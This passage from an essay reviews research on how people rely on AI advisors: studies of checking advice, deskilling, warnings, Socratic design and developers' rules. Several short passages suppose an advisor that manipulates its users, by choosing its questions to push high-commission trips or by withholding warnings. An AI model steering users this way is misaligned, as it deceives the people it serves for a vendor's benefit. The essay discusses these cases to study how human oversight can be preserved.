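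Park and colleagues then described new tasks and asked participants which advisor they would use. Participants rejected all three in 12% of cases when the advisor would only be consulted, and in 38% when it would act on their behalf. The tasks were imaginary, so the choices had no consequences. Still, people seem much warier of letting an AI act than of asking it for advice. This caution gives little protection to someone who always follows the advice, for example by sending every message a chatbot drafts.

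### Following an advisor that is right

The experiments in which people followed bad advice are good evidence of poor checking. The earring raises a different problem because its advice is never bad. A wearer who carefully checked every whisper and one who checked none would both do what it recommended. An experimenter could tell them apart only by giving them a wrong whisper, and the story doesn't have any.

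The findings of these studies about good advice fit the original argument fairly well. People followed wrong advice less and right advice more when Shaw and Nave gave them money and feedback. If the chatbot had always been right, the same people would presumably have followed it nearly every time, because they were paying attention. Better checking would then lead to more deference, as it does for the dealer who counts how often her AI is right.

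An older study, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), found that overriding an AI can make answers less accurate. Participants without specialist knowledge could change the answers of two early language models, which were right about half of the time. On the questions where participants did so, the models had been right 39% of the time and the participants were right 33% of the time. The participants had some sense of where the models were weak, but they didn't know enough to give better answers.

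The harm from not checking therefore depends on the advisor. People who trusted Marcoccia and colleagues' film expert lost money and gave fewer correct answers. Someone who never checks an advisor that is nearly always right loses almost nothing on most days, but may be harmed on the rare day when it is wrong, or if it starts to pursue a different goal. None of these experiments measured that harm. Marcoccia and colleagues say nobody has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually correct.

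These results could understate or overstate how closely people would follow an advisor like the earring. People may follow a reliable advisor more closely than they followed these unreliable ones, since they would have better reasons to. Or they may have been careless because a few cents and a film question weren't worth the effort, and would take more care over a mortgage. An experiment closer to the earring would use an advisor that is right 95% of the time on matters people care about, let them work with it for months, and then look at what they do when it is wrong.

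## Whether people can still check a better advisor, and keep the skill to do so

An advisor that is right 95% of the time is wrong about one decision in twenty, and its user doesn't know which. To correct it, she has to spot that mistake, even though she would make more mistakes than the advisor if she made all twenty decisions herself. People disagree about whether she can do this now, and whether she still could after years of relying on it.

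### Whether the person adds anything

Researchers can study this by comparing how well people do a task alone, how well an AI does it alone, and how well people do it with the AI's help. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread), but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

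The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both of them, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One of the experiments they discuss used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
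| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People corrected many of the AI's mistakes on the birds. On the hotel reviews, they would have scored 73% by accepting every AI answer, but their overrides lowered their score to 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, and the AI's accuracy on birds rose to 95% while people's stayed at 81%, overrides might lower the score on birds too.

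The update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in studies of generative AI, such as chatbots. Across 420 papers, which AI agents found and read, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. There had been some reason to think that newer AI would change the pattern, because the 2024 review found no overall gain or loss in its studies from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, points out.

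The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The human authors checked just 30 papers at each stage. Picking the better of two scores afterwards also slightly favours the winner, because luck affects every score. Still, the two reviews share almost no studies and reach the same general conclusion.

The older experiments may understate how well people can do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review. In a typical experiment, people did about 30 tasks in one session and never found out which answers were right. When the AI explained its answers and people were also told the right ones, people and AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone by 0.3, although the true figure could be zero. When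 the AI explained its answers but people weren't told the right ones, the pair fell short by 0.31. No experiment deliberately varied the feedback, so something else may explain the difference.

Berger and colleagues also had detailed records from three studies, in which people learned to follow a better AI more closely when they had useful information about when it was right. This would raise their scores, but partly because they overrode the AI less.

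People can also override an AI too much while checking it too little. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people in an online fact-checking experiment gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they overrated their own judgement. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident.

Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes research by Gérard Cachon, who argues that employers have to pay more to motivate careful checking as AI improves. Suppose checking a document takes £2 worth of an employee's effort and always reveals any mistake. If the AI makes a mistake in one document out of 10, the bonus for each mistake found has to be at least £20 to make checking worthwhile. If it makes a mistake in one out of 1,000, the bonus has to be at least £2,000.

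But control also depends on which mistakes a person catches, and average accuracy doesn't measure that. Someone who lowers an AI's accuracy by four points may still be worth keeping if she stops one disaster. Most of these experiments count every mistake equally, so they can't show whether she would. Still, people who can tell fake hotel reviews from real ones only 55% of the time do barely better than chance, and they probably wouldn't notice if the AI started to favour one hotel chain.

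People seem to matter more when the work itself is checking. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, tested how well teams could assess whether social science results were reproducible. People with AI help did better than teams led by AI, but no better than people working without it.

### Chess teams and a weakness in Go

Two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online chess tournament in 2005 using three ordinary computers. Some of their opponents were grandmasters who also had computers. Garry Kasparov credited their victory to how they worked with the machines, such as making them look deeper into particular positions. They weren't the best players there, but they knew when to doubt a program's first suggestion.

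That skill became less useful as the programs improved. There is no agreed date when humans stopped helping. In 2014, teams still did well against programs playing alone, but by the end of that decade a person could add very little at normal playing speeds. In correspondence chess, players may consult programs for days before each move, and nearly all games between the leading players now end in draws, so whatever the players add rarely wins a game.

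A more encouraging example comes from Go, where an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat one of the strongest programs in 14 out of 15 games in 2023, without a computer's help during play. Researchers had trained a second program to look for weaknesses in strong Go programs, and it found that they could overlook a slow attempt to encircle a large group of their stones, a danger that a decent human player would see. So an AI can be far better than people on average and still make mistakes that people can recognise once someone shows them where to look. However, finding the weakness took a huge number of practice games, each with a clear winner, and nobody can test career advice that way.

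### Teachers who had the right answer in front of them

People don't always correct a mistake, even when they have all the information they need to spot it. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise that had been marked 5 out of 10. The teachers also saw which of the student's five answers were right, so they could work out the fair mark by counting. In half of the cases, four answers were right and the fair mark was 8. In the rest, only one was right and the fair mark was 2. The researchers randomly told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI had, then asked what mark the exercise deserved.

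When the 5 was too harsh, teachers' marks were on average 1.39 points away from the fair mark if they believed the 5 came from a colleague, and 1.59 if they believed it came from an AI. The gap was about 14% larger for the AI, and the paper reports 22% after adjusting for differences between teachers. When the 5 was too generous, the average gap was 1.94 for a colleague and 1.82 for an AI, a difference that could easily be chance.

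A teacher who kept the 5 would have been off by 3 points. So teachers left about half of the error uncorrected when the mark was too harsh, and more than 60% when it was too generous, whoever had supposedly given the mark. This is at least as worrying as the effect of the AI label. But some teachers may not have seen a 5 as a mistake, since several said that marks should take account of things like illness and learning difficulties.

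Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, gave her theory about the harsh marks in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." Her theory doesn't fit all of the data, because teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague whether it was harsh or not, though the gap was smaller when it was harsh. They gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so they may have been justifying those choices.

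The AI label seemed to matter most for younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, but the differences between groups are uncertain. Each teacher marked only one exercise, by a fictional student, and the AI wasn't a better judge than the teachers were. The experiment shows that people may not fully use their right to override an AI, even when they have enough information to do so.

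### When checking is easier than deciding

Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to 8,633. But anyone can check the answer by multiplying 89 by 97. When an answer is easy to check like this, a person can use an advisor far better than she is without having to trust it.

Formal proofs extend this to much of mathematics. The author writes every step in a language such as Lean, and a small program called a kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. The kernel doesn't need to find the proof itself, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote it. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. A mathematician can accept those proofs without being able to come up with them. OpenAI acknowledges that the results without formal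 proofs could contain errors, so somebody still has to read those arguments.

A person also has to check that the AI proved the right statement. Suppose a manufacturer wants proof that a lift's doors never open between floors, and the AI proves that they never open while the lift is moving. The kernel accepts the proof, but the doors could still open if the lift gets stuck between floors. Spotting this takes no skill at proofs, but the person checking has to know what the manufacturer needs and read the proved statement carefully.

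Career advice is hard to check. A woman who becomes a nurse on an advisor's recommendation takes years to find out what nursing is like, and she never gets to compare it with life as an architect. Her feedback on the advice is both late and noisy. Berger and colleagues note that people learn badly from such feedback and well from feedback that is prompt and accurate.

Governments have one advantage here, because they can sometimes try both options. If a minister lets 100 randomly chosen schools start an hour later and compares them with 100 others, she sees what happens with and without the change. She can't do this with a peace treaty. Even the school trial may take three years, and by then her ministry will probably have switched to a newer AI than the one whose advice she tested.

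People can check parts of almost any advice. The future nurse can look up what nurses earn and ask a few of them about night shifts. This helps her catch false claims, but omissions are harder to notice. Even if all the facts are right, she still has to decide how much the salary matters to her compared with the nights.

### Doctors who worked with AI

In many jobs, checking an AI takes the same skill as doing the work. During a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, an AI can draw a box on the screen around anything that looks like a growth. To catch a growth the AI has missed, the doctor has to spot it herself. If working with the boxes makes her worse at spotting growths, she will also catch fewer of the ones the AI misses.

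The best-known evidence for this is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. They studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such an AI, and looked only at colonoscopies done without it. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months afterwards, that fell to 22.4% of 648.

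The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. The season or another change at the centres could also have contributed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against blaming AI alone.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

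| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. But Budzyń and colleagues, in the Polish study, measured unaided work during a period when doctors were also using AI for other patients, while the Norwegians measured it once doctors no longer had the AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary.

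There are other reasons not to treat the Norwegian trial as a refutation. The AI didn't help the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it. The trial's margin of error for them is also wide enough to include a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and more than a year passed between their first and last phases, so ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

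Two other studies point away from deskilling. Okumura and colleagues, whose work Pedersen and colleagues discuss, followed doctors for three years after an AI was introduced and found that their unaided detection did not decline, and that it improved among the doctors who already found the most. An editorial on these results, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes them as reassuring. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors in Poland who had trained with AI later did better on their own, but the study included only six doctors. One study suggests that experienced doctors can lose skill within months, but nobody has yet shown that this usually happens or that it lasts.

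### Taking the help away

Experiments can isolate the effect of AI help better than hospital studies can, though only over minutes or weeks. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people in the United States a series of fraction problems. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It had already been given the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and copy the result. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning for the last three problems.

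In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of those three problems and skipped 20%, while people who never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the researchers had excluded people who couldn't solve three of the earlier problems, and weak students could use the AI to meet that requirement. The second experiment, with 585 people after exclusions, fixed this with a test beforehand. The difference in problems solved was smaller (71% versus 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

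What people used the AI for seemed to matter more. These are the results for the last three problems in the second experiment:

| How people used the AI | Number of people | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or explanations | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| They had no AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |

The only difference that clearly comes from the AI is the 6 percentage points between the two randomly assigned groups. People who ignored the AI did 12 points better than people who never had one, although neither group got any help, so they must have been different to begin with, probably keener or better at fractions. People who asked for answers may have differed in the opposite direction, so asking may not explain all of their 12-point shortfall.

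Still, 6 points after about a quarter of an hour is a lot. It might disappear after a few minutes' practice or grow with daily use, and we can't tell which from this experiment. People also earned the same whether or not their answers were right, so they had little reason to persist once they no longer had the AI.

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether AI help harms learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several. Shen and Tamkin asked professional programmers to learn a new software library. Those who had AI did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards. In a study of 211 people, however, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an AI assistant raised people's scores when they later worked without it by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. People who asked the AI to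 explain things gained the most, while those who had it write text for them lost their advantage when they no longer had the AI.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment that varied the cost of asking an AI for help. Every group got better at solving puzzles alone. People without AI improved by 1.95 points on the experiment's reward scale, those who paid a lot for help by 1.66, and those who paid little by 1.32. This order would be expected if cheap help displaces practice, but the evidence is too weak to rule out chance.

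Experience may protect people too. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues in which patent lawyers wrote better drafts while they had AI. In a later task without AI, the senior lawyers did better than colleagues who had never used it, but the juniors, who presumably had the most to learn, did not.

### Learning from a stronger player

Chess players have trained with computers for decades without forgetting how to play. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On*, such training raised players' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, by roughly 11 points a year. Minkyu Shin and colleagues reported in 2023 that professional Go players made better decisions, and more moves that nobody had tried before, after Go programs became better than people. Their analysis covered 5.8 million moves played since 1950. Players could have memorised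 some of this from the programs, but a player who only memorises will struggle when her opponent does something unusual.

These players use the program differently from someone who types "answer?". A chess player chooses her own move first, sees how the game turns out, and then asks the computer what she should have played. She can then compare its answer with her own mistake. She also plays against the computer, so she still has to do the thinking. Because tournaments ban computers, she regularly finds out how good she is without one. Most jobs have no such ban, so the car dealer may go ten years without having to judge an engine alone.

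The fraction experiment comes close to testing whether it matters that people try a problem before seeing the solution. Everyone who submitted a wrong answer saw the correct solution straight away, including people without the AI. So the people who did better at the end had also seen solutions, but only after trying for themselves. They also had more practice, and the experiment can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of trying first. Liu and colleagues cite work by Bastani and colleagues, who found that access to GPT-4 while practising maths made school students worse at it afterwards. A version designed to guide students rather than give them answers did less harm.

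Even the best way of learning may not produce a person who can check the advisor. A gain of 11 Elo points raises a player's expected score against an equal opponent from 50% to just under 52%, and the best programs are hundreds of points ahead of the best people. A grandmaster who studies with a program every day gets better at chess, but in most positions where they disagree, she still can't tell why she is wrong.

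### Which skills are worth keeping

People often lose skills to machines, and most of those losses matter little. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars after she gets GPS. They don't think this disempowers her, because she doesn't need that skill to see the world accurately, judge what matters to her or act on her values.

The sailor can tell when the GPS is wrong without knowing how to navigate by the stars. If it shows her ship on land, she can look out of the window, and she can compare the depth of the water with her chart. But if an enemy jams the signal, she will know that the GPS has failed and have no idea where she is. The US Naval Academy began teaching celestial navigation again in 2015 partly for this reason. Sharma and colleagues' definition covers what happens to a person in a given situation, not what she is able to do,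 so it doesn't count the loss of a backup that she hasn't needed yet.

A person who relies on an advisor therefore has two skills to worry about: noticing when it is wrong and managing without it. The owner of a Lean proof can easily notice a mistake, even if she has no talent for finding proofs. The doctor with the camera needs the same trained eye to notice a mistake as to do the work, so she can't lose one skill and keep the other. Advice on engines is in between, because a dealer who can't judge an engine by ear can still pay a mechanic to open it.

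Some skills are safe as long as a few people keep them. A ship can manage with one officer who can navigate by the stars, and a hospital could keep a few doctors who regularly work without AI, provided their colleagues listen to them. But each person needs to keep the ability to tell what they want. A nurse can ask a friend whether her salary is fair or her hospital is badly run, but if she can no longer tell whether she likes the life her advisor chose for her, her friend can only guess.

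## Whether an advisor can be built to leave its user in charge

The car dealer and the Polish doctors used their AI as supplied. A company could instead try to design an advisor whose users keep checking its advice and keep their skills. The advisor could warn users, withhold its answer until they have given their own, or ask them questions instead of making recommendations. Most of these designs lose some of the benefit of good advice, and some preserve much more user control than others for the same loss.

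### Warnings

Everyone who wore the earring for life heard its warning and ignored it. The warning may have saved other people, but the book of 274 histories can't show how many, because someone who obeyed it at once would hardly count as a wearer. The warning was about the earring as a whole, so it didn't help wearers decide which later whispers to distrust.

The usual warning that a chatbot can make mistakes has the same limitation. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested such warnings in three experiments with 616 people. Participants played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease by judging whether pictures of tissue samples had more dark cells or more light ones. An AI labelled 60 samples for them and got ten wrong, all with the same mix of colours. Participants then judged another 25 samples without the AI. The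 table shows how often they misjudged the type of sample that the AI had got wrong.

| Experiment and group | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
|---|---|---|
| First, told that 20% of the advice was wrong | 13% | 7% |
| First, told that 80% of the advice was right | 20% | 13% |
| First, told nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| Second, general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Second, no warning | 30% | 28% |
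| Third, general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

In the second experiment, the general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes cut errors by nearly half. In the third, the same warning made no significant difference, whether the AI was on or off. Vicente and Matute still count it as a partial success because, once the AI was off, the warned group did not make significantly more errors than people who had never had its help, while the unwarned group did. This evidence is weak because a direct comparison of the warned and unwarned groups found no significant difference.

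The first experiment suggests that wording may matter, since "20% wrong" and "80% right" mean the same thing. But the difference between the two groups could also be due to chance.

In the third experiment, more than 80% of the people who used the AI said they had noticed mistakes, and on average they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. Belief that the AI was infallible does not explain why people followed it. The warning told them something most of them found out anyway. They needed to know which labels were wrong, and they could have seen that by looking at the cells, as the group without the AI did.

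Someone with an advisor better than she is often can't see its mistakes, so a general warning helps her even less and could make her decisions worse. If a warning led the car dealer to override a random fifth of the recommendations she disagreed with, she would judge 86 cars in 100 correctly instead of 90.

A more useful warning would apply to one recommendation, for example by telling the user that the AI has heard very few engines of this make. This takes little effort and gives her a reason to inspect that car. But it works only if the advisor can tell where its judgment is weak, and an advisor that is steering its user will leave out the warning where she needs it.

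### Rationing the advice or answering first

In the comments on Scott's story, gjm11 proposed rationing the earring and taking it off if its advice had no plausible rationale, and promised to commit to this rule by any means available. But gjm11 wondered whether the earring would still begin by advising its wearer to take it off, and would have done so if it had.

If the dealer rations her AI, using it on two days out of seven and working alone on the others, she judges about 76 cars in 100 correctly and loses most of the 20-point improvement that the AI offers. If she instead worked without it one day a week, she would misjudge only about three more cars in 100 than if she used it every day.

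If she rejects any advice that lacks a plausible rationale, she will follow only advice she can understand. This protects her from a faulty advisor that recommends something bizarre, but gives little protection from a dishonest one. The travel advisor, for example, could easily explain why its customer would enjoy a beach resort. She would also have to reject good advice whenever she couldn't follow the reasons for it, as Altman's president constantly would. A much better advisor may have the most to offer in those cases.

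A tool can also let people use the AI every day but make them commit to an answer before they see its recommendation. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this design and two similar ones, one that made people wait for the AI's suggestion and one that made them ask for it, on the task of reducing the carbohydrates in a meal. People accepted bad suggestions less often with these designs than when they saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away, though they still accepted some. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

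Answering first is a cheaper way to keep a skill than rationing. Suppose the dealer wants to practise on 20 cars out of 100. As before, a proper inspection takes £20 worth of her time, and a wrong judgement leaves her £200 worse off than a right one.

| How she practises on 20 cars | Cost of inspections | Cost of extra mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She works without the AI | £400 | £800 | £1,200 |
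| She answers first, then follows the AI | £400 | £0 | £400 |

She also gets the AI's verdict on each car right after giving her own, much as a chess player reviews her game with a computer. The record of her first answers lets her see if she has become worse at judging car engines since last year.

The weak point is that she may not try. If any answer unlocks the recommendation, a tired person can type whatever comes to mind. Even if she takes care, answering first improves her skill more than it increases her control. She still does best by following the AI in most disagreements, so its recommendation determines which cars she buys.

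### Questions instead of recommendations

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, the philosopher Philipp Koralus (2025) describes a dilemma. People who refuse AI advice may lose their agency, the ability to act effectively in a complicated world, particularly if they compete with people who accept it, while those who accept it may lose their autonomy, by which he means making judgements that are really their own. He wants advisors to work more like a good philosophy tutor, and thinks they can prevent both losses by asking questions.

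He argues that a question can lead you to change your mind by your own judgment, no matter who asks it. Suppose you look at your watch at noon and it shows noon, but it has stopped without your noticing. Did you know what time it was? Most people say no, although your belief was true and you had a good reason for it. If you thought that a justified true belief always counts as knowledge, you then have to reconsider, even though the person who asked the question didn't tell you what to conclude.

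Koralus calls the goal erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek word for a question. A judgement is in equilibrium if you would stick to it whichever of an appropriate range of questions you considered. You don't need to go through them all. For example, if you have stocked your fridge with care, you can take out whatever looks good and be fairly sure that more thought wouldn't change your choice, but you can't be if the fridge contains mostly cake and champagne. A good advisor would bring more of your judgements into equilibrium by raising the few questions that would change your mind and leaving out the rest.

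A tutor's own opinion influences which questions she asks, but her student can answer them differently than she would and reach a different but equally well-considered view. Similarly, an advisor could ask the future nurse how she copes with broken sleep and whether she would still want the job if it never paid more. Two people could answer the same questions and choose different careers.

Lara and Deckers (2019) had proposed something similar for moral decisions in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*. They present their assistant as an alternative to earlier proposals for using AI to make people more moral. As Erler and Müller explain, one of those proposals was an advisor that works out what a person's stated values imply and recommends an action. The Socratic assistant instead prods her to reason more carefully and reach her own view. Lara (2021), in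 *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argues that for AI to do better than human teachers at improving people morally, it must strengthen their capacity to decide for themselves rather than directly influence how they behave.

Erler and Müller also mention a more modest device that would alert people when their physical state, such as tiredness, makes a bad moral decision more likely. This warning is about the user rather than the advisor. It leaves the whole decision to her and only delays it.

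These are mostly arguments about what an advisor should do, and they don't show that people who use one decide better. The closest evidence comes from teaching. Bastani and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4 that guided students did less harm than one that gave them answers.

How much performance an advisor loses by asking questions depends on what its user is missing. It can ask the dealer whether she noticed a ticking sound, but the question doesn't help if she can't hear it. Even if good questions raised her accuracy from 70% to 80%, she would still make ten more mistakes per 100 cars than if she followed the AI. Questions work much better for decisions that depend on what the user wants. Only she can tell the advisor that, so answering its questions may improve the decision as well as keep it hers.

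### Choosing the questions

An advisor can also steer its user by choosing which questions to ask. The travel advisor could ask its customer when he last felt warm sand under his feet, and never ask whether he would prefer somewhere quiet by a lake. He would book the beach resort and feel that he had worked it out for himself. This may be harder to resist than a recommendation, because he hears no advice to override. The Consequence Glasses may have been harder to resist than the earring for the same reason.

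Koralus accepts that this can happen. "The sophist can superficially resemble the philosopher", he writes, giving the example of a hurried customer using a food delivery app. The customer would normally order fish and vegetables, and would choose the same after an hour's thought. Then the app asks whether he has seen what is most popular in his area today. He orders that instead because he worries about missing out, a reason he would reject after a little reflection.

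Koralus argues that the advisor must try to find the truth and help the user reach equilibrium. The user must also own it, so that no company or government can change its questions without her permission. Ownership would help guard against the vendor's aims, but the user would still need to know whether the advisor is trying to help her. That is as hard to establish when the advisor asks questions as when it makes recommendations. He also points out that personalised influence is difficult for the public to discuss, because no two people see the same thing.

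His standard suggests a way to test for steering, though. An auditor could take people who have just decided with an advisor's help and ask them the questions it left out. If the man with the beach resort hears about the lake and wants to change his booking, his judgement was not in equilibrium. If many customers change their minds, nearly always away from high-commission trips, the advisor has probably been choosing its questions to benefit the vendor. The auditor needs to know which questions matter, but not which holiday is right for each customer.

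### Developers' rules

Companies already write down how their chatbots should treat people who rely on them. Anthropic trains Claude on *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) tell Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions about her own life. If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can object but should then try to do it her way.

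They also tell Claude not to flatter people or foster reliance on itself that isn't in their genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse on reflection" relying on Claude. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can simply supply it, unless she has mentioned that she wants to become a better programmer. Claude should give emotional support to someone who comes for it, while showing that it cares about the other support in her life.

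This rule fits most cases where delegation seems harmless. Theodore can leave his investments to an advisor because he has thought about it and prefers to spend his time on other things. The rule also avoids forcing a lesson on every user. Askell and colleagues insist that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, and they openly state that Claude is central to Anthropic's commercial success.

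But the timing of the reflection matters. The earring's wearers never regretted following its advice, so after twenty years they would presumably have endorsed their reliance, but by then the earring had taken over the reflecting. The standard protects people much better if it refers to what they would have endorsed before they became dependent, given a fair description of what would happen to them. Claude also has to guess what a user would endorse, often from one conversation, while dependence builds up over hundreds. And according to the document itself, Claude's behaviour might not always match it.

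OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment, under the heading "No other objectives", that the model should aim to benefit the user and not to earn revenue or keep people on the site when that does them no good. A travel advisor following this rule would recommend the cottage. But the rule covers only the advisor's aims, which were not the problem with the earring, so a model could follow it perfectly and still end up making all of its users' decisions.

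Written rules don't show how models behave, so researchers have built a test called *HumanAgencyBench* (2025). It uses language models to write realistic user requests and to grade other models' replies on six behaviours, including encouraging learning and leaving important decisions to the user. *HumanAgencyBench* found low to moderate support for human agency in the assistants of the time, with large differences between developers.

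Anthropic's models did best overall on the benchmark but worst at avoiding value manipulation, so a good overall score can hide a weakness in the behaviour that matters most to someone worried about steering. Models that were more capable or better at following instructions did not consistently support agency more. If this is still true of newer models, developers can't expect the problem to disappear as their models improve.

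The benchmark grades what a model writes and doesn't measure how it affects the reader. A reply can encourage a user to learn, for example, but she can still skip to the answer at the bottom.

### Two tests of the user

The essay that described chatbots as the first earrings on sale ended with two tests of whether to trust one. It should leave you more powerful after you take it off, and it should let you throw it away easily. Both test the user as much as the advisor, and researchers could measure both.

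In 2012 pktechgirl asked Scott a question about growth that came close to the first test, because it compared learning with the earring to learning without it. This is the right comparison because someone who has used an advisor for a year may have improved only through practice. Researchers therefore need to assign people at random to work with or without the advisor, take it away after some months, and compare the two groups on the same tasks.

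Vicente and Matute's third experiment was a very small version of this test, and their AI failed it, at least with the people who got no warning. The AI assistant in Contractor and Reyes's study passed, so the test is hard but possible to pass.

Requiring an advisor to make its users better at every skill, including ones like navigating by the stars, would be too demanding. A more sensible standard would require improvement only in the skills users want to keep, and no decline in their ability to notice when the advisor is wrong. Researchers can measure that ability by giving users deliberately wrong recommendations.

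The earring itself shows why the second test is harder to define. Kadmi had no trouble removing it, and it even recommends its own removal. If discarding an advisor easily only means that nothing stops you, the earring passes. A better measure would look at what happens afterwards:

- how many of the people who decide to stop using the advisor are still without it a month later
- how long they take to decide as well as similar people who never had it
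- how much of their history they can take to another advisor, and how long that takes.

Researchers could also ask how much money someone would want to give up the advisor for a month. A high price would prove little, since people would also want a lot to give up their glasses. A price that rose steadily while the advice stayed the same would be more worrying, because it would suggest people were getting worse at managing without the advisor. An organisation could run a simpler check by switching its AI off for a day every few months, as it would hold a fire drill.

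An advisor can pass one test and fail the other. A driver can delete a navigation app in seconds but may then get lost in her own city. A ferry company's directors may have learned a lot from their AI and still be unable to drop it, because a rival would then undercut them, and no feature of the AI can remove that pressure.

### Why a good design may not sell

A travel advisor that passes the first test teaches its customer to plan better trips. Suppose he improves until his own choice would be worth 70 to him instead of 50. He would then turn down the beach resort, which is worth 55, so the advisor would have to offer at least the city break, worth 75. Teaching him would give him a better holiday and make him harder to steer, but it would also cut the company's commission from £60 to £20.

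A company funded by subscriptions has less reason to recommend bad trips, but it earns nothing from customers who have learned to manage without it. Even a well-intentioned company has to sell something people want to use. Most people in Liu and colleagues' fraction experiment used the AI mainly to get answers, and Buçinca and colleagues' participants disliked the designs that protected them best. Koralus asks who would privately buy an agent that gives them gruesome warnings about what they drink if they had an alternative.

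He nevertheless wants advisors to compete in an open market, partly on how easy they are to use. This could help people find an advisor that suits them, but one that simply answers will usually be easier to use than one that asks five questions first. According to a Nautilus interview published after ChatGPT became famous, nobody had yet developed the Socratic assistant commercially, although some companies had contacted Lara about it. AI companies have since added study modes that guide students with questions, but students can switch them off when they want the answer.

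People sometimes pay for things that make life harder. They hire personal trainers, and chess players buy programs that show them their mistakes. The volunteers who discovered how often they asked chatbots to decide for them said they wanted to do it less. There is probably a market for advisors that keep people capable, especially among those who choose one before they are tired or in a hurry. But these advisors will mostly reach people who already care about the problem, because someone who has stopped noticing their dependence has no reason to look for one.

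Schools, employers and regulators can decide how a whole group uses AI. A hospital could buy an AI that, at least in some procedures, hides its markings until the doctor has marked what she sees, and it could test its doctors without the AI every year. If a regulator required this of all hospitals, none would lose patients to a faster competitor by complying. Airlines pay for pilots to practise emergencies in simulators because the rules require it. Imposing similar rules on people who ask a chatbot about their marriage would intrude on their lives more than the chatbot does.
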